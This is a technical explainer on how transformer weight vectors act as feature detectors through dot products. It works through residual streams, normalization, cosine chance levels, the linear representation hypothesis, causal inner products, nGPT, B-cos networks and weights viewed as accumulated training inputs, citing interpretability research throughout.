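# How weight vectors in a transformer detect features through the dot product

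## The residual stream and the weight vectors that read it

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every piece of text that might come next. Much of its arithmetic consists of repeated dot products. A dot product multiplies two equally long lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In a transformer, one list is a weight vector, which stays fixed after training, and the other is a vector that represents the text so far, which changes with every input. Their dot product is large when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point away from each other.

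A weight vector is therefore a simple detector, and its dot product with the current vector measures how far that vector points in the same direction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, would like to infer what a weight vector detects from the direction it points. Sometimes this works very well. Understanding when it should work requires knowing what the current vector contains and which weights multiply it.

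### A running sum

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Take Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of three models that Meta released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same 4,096 numbers and adds it on:

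x_mid = x + Attention(x, and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. They say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it multiplies its own result by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. The two words are metaphors for these operations and mean nothing more. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this picture to ask what information any given component reads from the current state and which direction it writes back for later components.

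After the last layer, the model reads the stream a final time by taking its dot product with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues show what training does to these output vectors with a thought experiment in which every layer is removed, leaving only the embeddings and output vectors. The score of token B after token A is then the dot product of B's output vector with A's embedding, and the best that training can do is match how often B follows A. The output vector for "Obama" therefore ends up with a large dot product with the embedding of "Barack", even though nobody labelled either vector.

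### Rows read, columns write

A matrix is a stack of weight vectors. Suppose a matrix W has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 3), and multiply it by x = (2, 1, 1). The first row gives 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and the second gives 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, so Wx = (4, 2). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that entry i of the product is the dot product of row i with x. Each row of an input matrix is a read vector, so a matrix with 14,336 rows contains 14,336 separate detectors.

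Writing to the residual stream is easier to follow by looking at the columns of the output matrix. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a matrix times a vector can also be viewed as a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, with the vector's entries as the weights. Each column of an output matrix is a write vector, which is multiplied by the corresponding entry and added to the stream.

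An MLP neuron both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. It takes the dot product of its read vector w with the stream x and may add a constant b, the bias. The result, w · x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function turns this into the activation a. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds a times its write vector u to the stream. Llama's neurons are gated, meaning each has two read vectors and multiplies their results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call the two the gate and the linear input. The linear input is also called the up-projection.

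This report follows the convention of Elhage and colleagues, which puts the matrix on the left and treats the stream as a column, so read vectors are rows and write vectors are columns. Some papers and much code put the stream on the left instead, which makes the read vectors columns. If the matrix is not square, the lengths of its rows and columns show which ones read from or write to the stream, because those vectors have as many entries as the stream does. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 entries.

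| Matrix | What it does | Vectors per layer in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | reads | 14,336 rows |
| MLP linear input (up-projection) | reads | 14,336 rows |
| Attention query | reads | 4,096 rows |
| Attention key | reads | 1,024 rows |
| Attention value | reads | 1,024 rows |
| MLP output | writes | 14,336 columns |
| Attention output | writes | 4,096 columns |

The MLP rows make up 2 × 14,336 × 32 = 917,504 read vectors. Attention adds another 196,608 rows, based on the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which gives 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions each, sharing 8 sets of keys and values. A single query or key row means less on its own than a neuron's row, because the model only uses products of whole queries with whole keys. The table lists no biases, so in this model the dot product is the pre-activation.

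### What follows from adding

Because layers only add to the stream, one can take any dot product apart. Write e for the embedding, u_j for each write vector that earlier layers used, and a_j for the number that multiplied it. Leave aside normalization, which rescales the stream before each read. Then

x = e + Σ a_j u_j, and so w · x = w · e + Σ a_j (w · u_j).

Each earlier component contributes a term to a later neuron's pre-activation. The factor w · u_j depends only on the weights, so one can compute it without running the model. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act like direct connections between components that may be many layers apart. The sum is linear in what the components write, but the model as a whole is not linear in the text, because each a_j has passed through a nonlinear function or through attention before it enters the sum.

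A second consequence is that the stream has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues put it, meaning that nothing in this architecture gives its 1,207th coordinate a meaning of its own. Applying the same rotation to every embedding, read vector and write vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the model behaves identically. Examining a read vector entry by entry is therefore no use, because the information is in how the vector lies relative to other vectors in the same space. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something.

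Many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, 229,376 neurons across 16 layers have written to 4,096 dimensions, or 56 neurons per dimension. Elhage and colleagues calculate 100 per dimension halfway through a 50-layer model whose MLPs have the usual four neurons per residual stream dimension. This many write vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and models appear to use the overlap to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

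### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a plural noun. To say that a read vector detects a feature, we have to assume something about how the stream represents it. The usual assumption is that the feature is a direction, a vector v, and that the stream contains more of v when the property holds. Gerstner and Schütze count a direction as present in the stream when its dot product with the stream is well above zero.

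The general claim that networks represent features in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces it to word vectors, where king minus queen came out close to man minus woman. Researchers later found directions in language models for sentiment, for latitude and longitude, and for the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing the bridge direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pushed the model's output toward the bridge. There are also well-documented exceptions. Days of the week and months lie on circles, numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and one family of recurrent networks stores a token's position in concentric shells. Some relations have a linear form when the pair often appears together in the training data (country and capital) and lack one when it does not (company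 and CEO).

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, almost certainly false for transformers, but grants that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute the weak form, that some features are directions, and they propose to test the claim one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset. That seems right. Features that aren't single directions are less of a problem for read vectors than they might appear, because two dot products are enough to locate a point on a circle, such as a point that stands for Tuesday. But neither read vector would represent Tuesday by itself, and anyone who inspected only one would miss what the pair computes.

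### Probes and read vectors

The standard tool for finding a direction is the probe. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the residual stream vector x at some layer, labels each input for a property, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b predicts the label. If it also predicts the labels of new inputs, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is labelled. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and others of a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which seemed to be evidence against a linear representation. The researchers then changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose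 to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. The model did represent the stones linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour.

A probe and a neuron's read vector use the same formula, w · x + b, but training fits them to different targets. It fits a probe's w to labels that a person supplied, whereas it adjusts a read vector's w, along with all the model's other weights, to lower the model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. The read vector therefore comes without a label, and there may be no short English phrase that describes what it detects.

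A read vector has one advantage over a probe, though, because its dot product is by construction a step in the model's computation, even if its effect on the output may be tiny. Zhao warns that a probe may correlate with a concept that the model never uses, and Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being decodable and later computation depending on it. A researcher who probes for a known property therefore has to show that the model uses it. A read vector is already in use, but the researcher has to find out which property it detects.

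A read vector is a different kind of object from a write vector, which is a direction added to the stream, even though a computer stores each as 4,096 numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by changing the coordinates. If x = (3, 1) and w = (2, 5), then w · x = 11. Doubling the first coordinate of the space turns x into (6, 1) and a write vector (1, 0) into (2, 0), but the read vector w has to become (1, 5) to keep the dot product at 11. Read and write vectors therefore change in the same way under a rotation but not under a stretch. Saying that a read vector "points at" a feature's direction assumes something about the geometry of the stream that the dot product doesn't require.

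A third kind of vector that uses the same formula is found in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations x from a list of feature activations f. The SAE computes f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and then reconstructs x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec. In the version that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes, the loss adds a penalty on the size of f to the reconstruction error, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is a read vector that detects one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a write vector that adds that feature to the reconstruction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls these detection and representation directions. The list f usually has many more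 entries than the stream has dimensions. For example, the SAEs that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies to the small model GPT-2 have about 32,000 entries for a stream of 768 dimensions.

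## The dot product as a cosine scaled by two lengths

The arithmetic of a dot product does not look like measuring an angle, but school geometry shows that the two are closely related. Draw w and x as arrows from the same point. The vector w − x joins their tips, and the law of cosines gives the squared length of that third side:

|w − x|² = |w|² + |x|² − 2 |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and θ is the angle between the arrows. Multiplying out (w − x) · (w − x) gives the same squared length as |w|² + |x|² − 2 (w · x). Comparing the two expressions leaves

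w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) use this identity to describe an ordinary neuron, then propose a replacement for that neuron. The last factor in the identity is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which depends only on their directions. The length |w| is fixed after training and scales the neuron's response at any given angle. The length |x| changes from token to token and scales the dot products with all the layer's read vectors equally.

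The bias sets how small the angle has to be. A ReLU neuron is active when w · x + b is above zero, which rearranges to

cos θ > −b / (|w| |x|)

With |w| = 1, |x| = 64 and b = −6.4, the neuron activates only when the cosine of the angle between w and x is above 0.1. Without a bias, it activates whenever the angle is under 90 degrees. This makes it unselective, because half of all directions meet that condition.

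### Normalization fixes one of the lengths

The threshold depends on |x|, and the stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. Transformers therefore normalize a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. The formula is

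RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, d is the number of dimensions, and g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. RMS(x) equals |x| / √d, so dividing x by it produces a vector x̂ of length √d, regardless of the length of x. In Llama 3.1 8B that length is 64.

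The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean μ of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and adds a learned shift β at the end:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

The result again has length √d before the gain and shift, because σ is the root mean square of the centred entries. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes that the two methods give identical results for a vector whose mean is already zero. Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that models could do without the centring. Their models without it performed comparably and ran 7 to 64 percent faster.

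The gain stretches the vector again and spoils its tidy length, but one can move it into the weights. Both w · (g ⊙ x̂) and (g ⊙ w) · x̂ are the sum of w_i g_i x̂_i over all coordinates, so they are equal. Replacing every read vector w by g ⊙ w, known as folding in the gain, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and lets the read vectors act directly on x̂. A LayerNorm shift contributes w · β, which is the same for every input and goes into the bias. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, fold these parameters into both the MLP input matrix and the output vectors before they analyse anything. With w now standing for the folded vector,

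w · x̂ = √d |w| cos θ

For any one neuron, √d and |w| are constant, so only the angle varies between inputs. Ranking inputs by their dot product with w therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

Ranking neurons on one input by dot product can give a different order than ranking them by cosine, because their read vectors can differ in length. For example, the input x = (3, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of √3, so x̂ is about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The read vector (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a dot product of 1.73 and a cosine of 0.87. The read vector (1, 1, 0, 0) has a lower cosine, 0.82, but gives a higher dot product, 2.31, because it is longer. Anyone searching a layer for the neuron that best matches a direction therefore has to choose which measure to sort by.

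A weight vector's length is also a poor guide to its importance. In a gated neuron, multiplying the linear-input row by 10 and dividing the write vector by 10 does not change what the neuron adds to the stream. The gate row is different because the gate's nonlinear function is not proportional to its input. A longer gate row makes the gate open more abruptly as the angle between the row and the input shrinks.

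Adding a small vector to the stream changes the stream's length as well as its direction, so after normalization the effect on w · x̂ is not exactly proportional to the dot product of w with the added vector. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, needed to know how much this matters, because their method traces the direction corresponding to a difference between two output scores back through earlier layers, and each normalization on the way might change that direction.

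If we leave out the centring, w · x̂ rises fastest when x moves along the part of w perpendicular to x, since moving along x only changes its length. If the cosine between w and x is c, this direction has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with w. That is 0.995 at c = 0.1, so the direction is nearly the same as w's, but it falls to 0.6 at c = 0.8.

Dunefsky and Cohan prove that if w is drawn at random from a normal distribution and d is at least 8, the expected angle is below 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)), which is 1.8 degrees for d = 4,096. They acknowledge that the directions they study may not be random draws. When they compared directions computed through LayerNorm with those computed as if it were absent, the lowest cosine they measured was 0.998. For most purposes, a read vector is therefore also a read vector of the stream before normalization, up to a scale factor.

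### Neurons that act through the length

That approximation misses nearly everything about some neurons in the final layer. Stolfo and colleagues studied what they call entropy neurons, whose write vectors are unusually long but have almost no effect on the relative scores of the tokens. Training normally penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably serve some function.

The output matrix nearly ignores some directions of its input. A singular value decomposition finds how much a matrix stretches each direction, and in GPT-2 Small the stretch is almost zero for roughly the last dozen of the output matrix's 768 directions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. Their output makes the stream longer while barely changing its dot products with the output vectors, and the final LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by its greater length.

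Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 8, and an entropy neuron adds a vector at right angles to the rest of the stream and three quarters as long. The new length is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times the old one, so after normalization the scores fall to 8 and 6.4. The first token still scores higher, but its probability against the other drops from 0.88 to 0.83. In terms of the cosine identity, the neuron has tilted the normalized vector away from all the output vectors.

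To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the divisor fixed. Entropy neurons also appear in LLaMA2 7B, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. A researcher who looked only at the dot products of these neurons' write vectors with the output vectors would conclude that the neurons have no effect.

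### What counts as a large cosine

Cosines near 1 are rare in a space of thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from two or three dimensions mislead. We can find the chance level by fixing one vector and drawing the other at random from all directions. If we rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. By symmetry the cosine has mean 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result to set the scale of attention scores.

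For d = 4,096, the standard deviation of the cosine due to chance is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. In a model without biases, the pre-activation divided by |w| equals √d cos θ, which is the cosine measured in these standard deviations.

A search over many vectors needs a higher cosine threshold to rule out chance matches. One method for removing knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B searches all 917,504 of its MLP read vectors. The largest of N random draws from a bell curve is typically a little under √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and for this search √(2 ln N) is 5.2. The best match to a meaningless direction would therefore have a cosine of about 0.08.

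Even a perfect detector can have a cosine of only 0.1 with the residual stream. Suppose the stream is the sum of 100 features of equal size at right angles to each other. A read vector that points exactly along one of them has a cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1 with the stream. The cosine is low because most of what the stream contains at any moment is irrelevant to any one neuron but still adds to the stream's length, which the cosine divides by.

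The cosine between two neurons' read vectors also affects how well one neuron's dot product predicts the other's. Dunefsky and Cohan show that if x is equally likely to be any vector of a given length whose dot product with y₁ is k, its average dot product with y₂ is k (y₁ · y₂) / |y₁|². They call the factor that multiplies k the coupling coefficient. If two read vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, a normalized x whose dot product with the first is 10 has an average dot product of 9 with the second. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical deviation from 9 is only about 0.4. But their theorem allows values from about −19 to 37, so an input chosen for the purpose could give even these two neurons very different dot products.

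All of this assumes that activations point in every direction equally often, which they do not. If they varied equally along 100 of the 4,096 dimensions and not at all along the others, the cosine between two unrelated activations would have a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than 0.016. The cosine between an unrelated activation and a read vector that lies mostly in those 100 dimensions would vary about as much.

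Real models are less extreme but clearly uneven. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the spread of the directions sparse autoencoders learn follows a power law, with a few dimensions taking much more than their share. The power law is steepest in the middle layers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the unevenness of the activations themselves in OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. During pretraining, the unevenness went through three phases rather than changing steadily in one direction. So 1/√d is only a lower bound on the chance level. A safer baseline is the distribution of cosines between the read vector and many activations from ordinary text, at the same layer of the same model, against which the cosine of interest can be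 compared.

### Offsets and oversized coordinates

One cause of high baselines is an offset that all activations share. Suppose each activation is m + z, where m is the same for every input and z varies. If m has length 3, z has length 1, and the z parts of two inputs are at right angles to m and to each other, the two activations have a cosine of 9/10 even though they share only m. The token embeddings of GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, have such a large offset, so any two of them have a high cosine until one subtracts the average embedding.

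For a read vector the damage is smaller than the cosine suggests, because w · (m + z) = w · m + w · z and the first term acts like a bias. It is nearly constant, varying only because normalization divides it by a length that varies. This matters for models such as Llama that have no biases, because a negative w · m can still raise the threshold and make a neuron selective. The angle at which such a neuron becomes active is then not very informative by itself. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine makes it more useful and, as Yao and colleagues point out, independent of where the origin of the space lies.

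LayerNorm subtracts the mean over one vector's coordinates, which removes only the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). An offset shared between inputs can point in any direction, so this centring does not generally remove it. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and keeps that component too. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that the lack of centring can make activations vary more from layer to layer.

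Language models can also develop a few coordinates with enormous values, known as massive activations. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 200 and all the others are 1 or −1. That coordinate accounts for 91 percent of the squared length, so two tokens that share it have a cosine of about 0.91 even if their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated. A read vector with a zero in that position can reach a cosine of at most 0.3 with either token, because normalization has shrunk everything it reads by a factor of more than three. The gain at such a coordinate may be so small that the layer hardly reads it, which is another reason to fold the gain in before drawing conclusions from a cosine.

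The baseline can differ between words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines in BERT, an early transformer, with human judgements. The cosines understated how similar two uses of a frequent word are, and the effect remained after controlling for words with several meanings. They conjecture that frequent and rare words occupy the embedding space differently.

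### Equal dot products, different cosines

The cosine has a more basic weakness, which would remain even if activations were spread perfectly evenly. As in the earlier example of a doubled coordinate, read vectors can compensate for a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A multiplies every activation, the compensating matrix is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped, written A⁻ᵀ:

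(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ax) = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w · x

The angles, however, can change. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, x = (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and w = (1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0). Their dot product is still 1, but their cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.995. The cosine between x and a second read vector, (0, 1), falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive:

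| Change of coordinates | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Cosines, lengths, distances | Single coordinates |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling | Cosines, rankings of nearest neighbours | Lengths, distances |
| Any invertible linear map | Dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another | Cosines, lengths, distances |

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this freedom can make cosines arbitrary in linear recommender models. These models learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and predict interest from the dot product. Training penalizes large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, one can stretch any coordinate of the user vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the item vectors by the same factor without affecting the predictions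 or the penalty. This rescaling does change the cosines between items. In one special case, a permitted choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable choices of stretch produced very different similarities between items. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as with the common technique of weight decay, the solution is unique up to rotation and the cosines are well defined. They add that nobody knows whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They proved their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one.

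Cosines are less arbitrary in a transformer with normalization than in their recommender. If someone applied a matrix A to the whole residual stream and tried to compensate in the read vectors, RMSNorm would divide by the length of Ax instead of the length of x. The compensation would work for all inputs only if A changed every length by the same factor. That leaves rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, none of which affects a cosine. The stretch in the example is still possible between the gain and the read vector, because a gain of 10 on the first coordinate and a read entry of 0.1 have the same product as 1 and 1. Two models that behave identically could therefore have cosines of 0.71 and 0.995 after the gain. Folding multiplies each gain by its read entry and gives 0.71 for both models.

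Inside an attention head, one can again rewrite the query and key matrices without changing the function the model computes, because the model uses only the products of queries with keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Such a rewrite can change which tokens KeyDiff discards. They don't dispute that the method works, but they do dispute that these cosines explain anything about the model's computation. There is a better case for explaining the computation with cosines between read vectors and the residual stream. Those cosines still describe only one trained set of weights, and Yao and colleagues would want to see them hold up across training runs before anyone treats them as more general.

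### Choosing an inner product

A cosine that is well defined may still fail to track meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, approach this from the output end of the model. The probabilities of the next token depend only on dot products between the final vector and the output vectors. Transforming the output vectors by A and the final vector by A⁻ᵀ leaves every probability alone, so the training loss cannot favour one geometry over another. (A final normalization narrows the choice of A, as above, but does nothing to make the remaining geometry match the meanings of words.)

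Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product (a generalized dot product) that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. They call such an inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

Finding one by testing pairs of concepts would take far too many pairs. Instead they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This lets them estimate the inner product from the covariance matrix C of the output vectors, which records how much those vectors vary in each direction:

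⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

The new inner product gives less weight to directions in which all output vectors vary a lot. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, so they look like the same concept. Their new inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. The result also no longer depends on the choice of A, because C changes along with the vectors and cancels the effect of A.

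The causal inner product relates the direction used to read a concept to the direction used to write it. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is a read direction, and its dot product with the final vector is proportional to the log-odds of one word against the other. Multiplying the read direction by C⁻¹ gives a write direction. Adding the write direction to the final vector raises the odds of the female word and, according to a theorem by Park and colleagues, does not change the odds of French against English. There is no such guarantee for adding the read direction. Park and colleagues tested the construction on LLaMA-2 and found that both kinds of direction worked for a variety of concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same change of coordinates to put contexts and tokens into a shared space.

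The orthogonality is weaker evidence for the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique of this line of work, argues that such results are trivially true in high dimensions. It reports the same geometry in random, untrained output vectors after rescaling them to vary equally in all directions, and it reports that meaningless categories form the same shapes as animals do. These results are unsurprising given the chance levels above, since almost any two directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles. The case for the causal inner product therefore depends on whether the read and write directions it produces predict and change what a model does.

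### Networks that build in the cosine

One can also design a network in which lengths hardly vary, instead of correcting for them afterwards. In nGPT, the normalized transformer that Loshchilov and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, every row of the input matrices has length 1, and so does the residual stream. The training program rescales the matrices after each step. Each dot product between a read vector and the stream is therefore a cosine without any adjustment.

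Cosines in high dimensions are tiny, however, and a gate's nonlinear function is almost a straight line near zero. nGPT therefore multiplies the gate's cosines by √d and by a learned scale for each neuron. The scaling that vector lengths used to provide is now in separate parameters that one can inspect. The stream is also no longer a plain sum, because each layer moves it part of the way toward that layer's own normalized output and rescales the result to length 1, which shrinks or stretches everything that earlier layers wrote.

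The design was intended to speed up training. In the original experiments, models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed 4 to 20 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, although each step took 60 to 80 percent longer. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reports a smaller advantage for a modern design with 30 billion parameters, which needed about half as many training tokens as its unnormalized counterpart. That result comes from a combination of changes, including a modified optimizer, and the paper does not test each change separately.

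Their paper also notes that in ordinary transformers, the length of a token's output vector multiplies that token's score in every context, so a token can outscore another whose vector is better aligned with the residual stream. The read vector (1, 1, 0, 0) outscored (1, 0, 0, 0) in the same way, because it is longer.

B-cos networks go further and change what happens to the cosine. Böhle and colleagues give each weight vector length 1 and raise the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

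B-cos(x; w) = |x| · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary dot product. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so poorly aligned inputs nearly vanish. The output cannot exceed |x| and reaches it only when w and x point in the same direction. Training that rewards large outputs for the correct class therefore pushes weights to line up with the inputs they respond to. *COMIX* (2025), which uses these networks to explain image classifications, calls this alignment "a key objective rather than a byproduct of training".

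Böhle and colleagues built image classifiers this way, including versions of standard architectures, with accuracy similar to the originals. For each image, the whole network reduces to a single matrix, and the row for a class shows a recognizable picture of what the network responded to.

In the same paper, Böhle and colleagues trained a single unit to tell a cluster of red points from a second class, then trained it again with the second class moved elsewhere. With a large B, the best weight vector pointed at the red cluster both times. With B = 1, which gives an ordinary weight vector, the best direction changed clearly even though the red points had not moved. An ordinary weight vector has to separate the two classes, so its best direction depends on both.

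## Why a weight vector points toward what it detects, and when it does not

Researchers often guess a neuron's feature from the direction of its read vector, although the direction of an ordinary weight vector also depends partly on what it has to exclude. Three good arguments support this practice, but each holds under conditions that a trained transformer only partly meets.

### The input with the largest response

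Among inputs x of a given length, w · x depends only on the angle between x and w, so the input that maximizes it points in the same direction as w. This argument suits transformers well because normalization gives every input the same length before applying the gain.

It covers all vectors of that length, but the model produces only some of them. In the earlier example of 100 equal features, a perfect detector had a cosine of only 0.1 with the stream, so inputs near the optimum may never occur. We usually want to know which property of real inputs raises the response, and that depends on the data as well as on w.

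### The best detector in even noise

Now suppose that training needs a detector for a particular feature. Write the input as x = z v + n, where v is the feature's direction with length 1, z is the feature's strength, and n is everything else. Assume that n averages zero and has the same variance σ² in every direction. The response is

w · x = z (w · v) + w · n

The variance of the second term is σ²|w|², whichever way w points. Dividing the square of the first term by this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

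z² (w · v)² / (σ² |w|²) = (z² / σ²) cos² φ

Here φ is the angle between w and v. The length of w cancels, and the signal-to-noise ratio is highest when w is parallel to v. Engineers call a detector with this alignment the matched filter. A detector 45 degrees away from v has half the matched filter's ratio.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* by considering training. Noise that is equally strong in every direction has no structure that the weights could cancel, and its main effect is to penalize long weight vectors, as weight decay does. Of all the vectors with w · v = 1, which measure the feature at its true strength, the shortest points along v, so the penalty favors it.

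### Weights as accumulated inputs

The third argument concerns how a weight vector gets its direction. Let y = w · x be the response to one input and L the loss. A small change in the weight w_i changes y by x_i times as much, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂y) x_i

The factor ∂L/∂y is the same for every i, so the whole gradient is a single number times x. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η (∂L/∂y) x from w. If we write e_t for −η ∂L/∂y at training input t, then after T inputs

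w = w₀ + Σ e_t x_t

The weight vector is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of the inputs it received. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this for whole matrices and trace the mathematics back to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. Taking the dot product of both sides with a new input gives what they call the dual form:

w · x = w₀ · x + Σ e_t (x_t · x)

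The response to a new input depends on how similar it is to each training input, measured by the dot product. An input at right angles to all of them gets only w₀ · x, the same response as before training. Irie and colleagues used the formula to find which training examples contributed to a prediction. They worked with small image classifiers and recurrent language models because the method has to store every input the layer received.

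The coefficients e_t can be negative, because training adds an input to w when a larger response would have lowered the loss and subtracts it when a smaller response would have. A difference between inputs can point in a direction that is not close to any single input, so the sum alone does not show that w resembles anything it detects. In a transformer, x_t is the stream vector that the earlier layers computed at step t, after normalization and gain. Those layers have changed since, so the same text may now produce a different vector.

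Developers usually train language models with the optimizer Adam and with weight decay, which change the formula in different ways. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a constant learning rate and one input per step, this gives

w = (1 − ηλ)^T w₀ + Σ (1 − ηλ)^(T−t) e_t x_t

This is still a weighted sum of inputs, but older inputs count for less and the random starting vector w₀ fades. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 percent of w₀ remains after 100,000 steps. Weight decay therefore makes the argument somewhat stronger.

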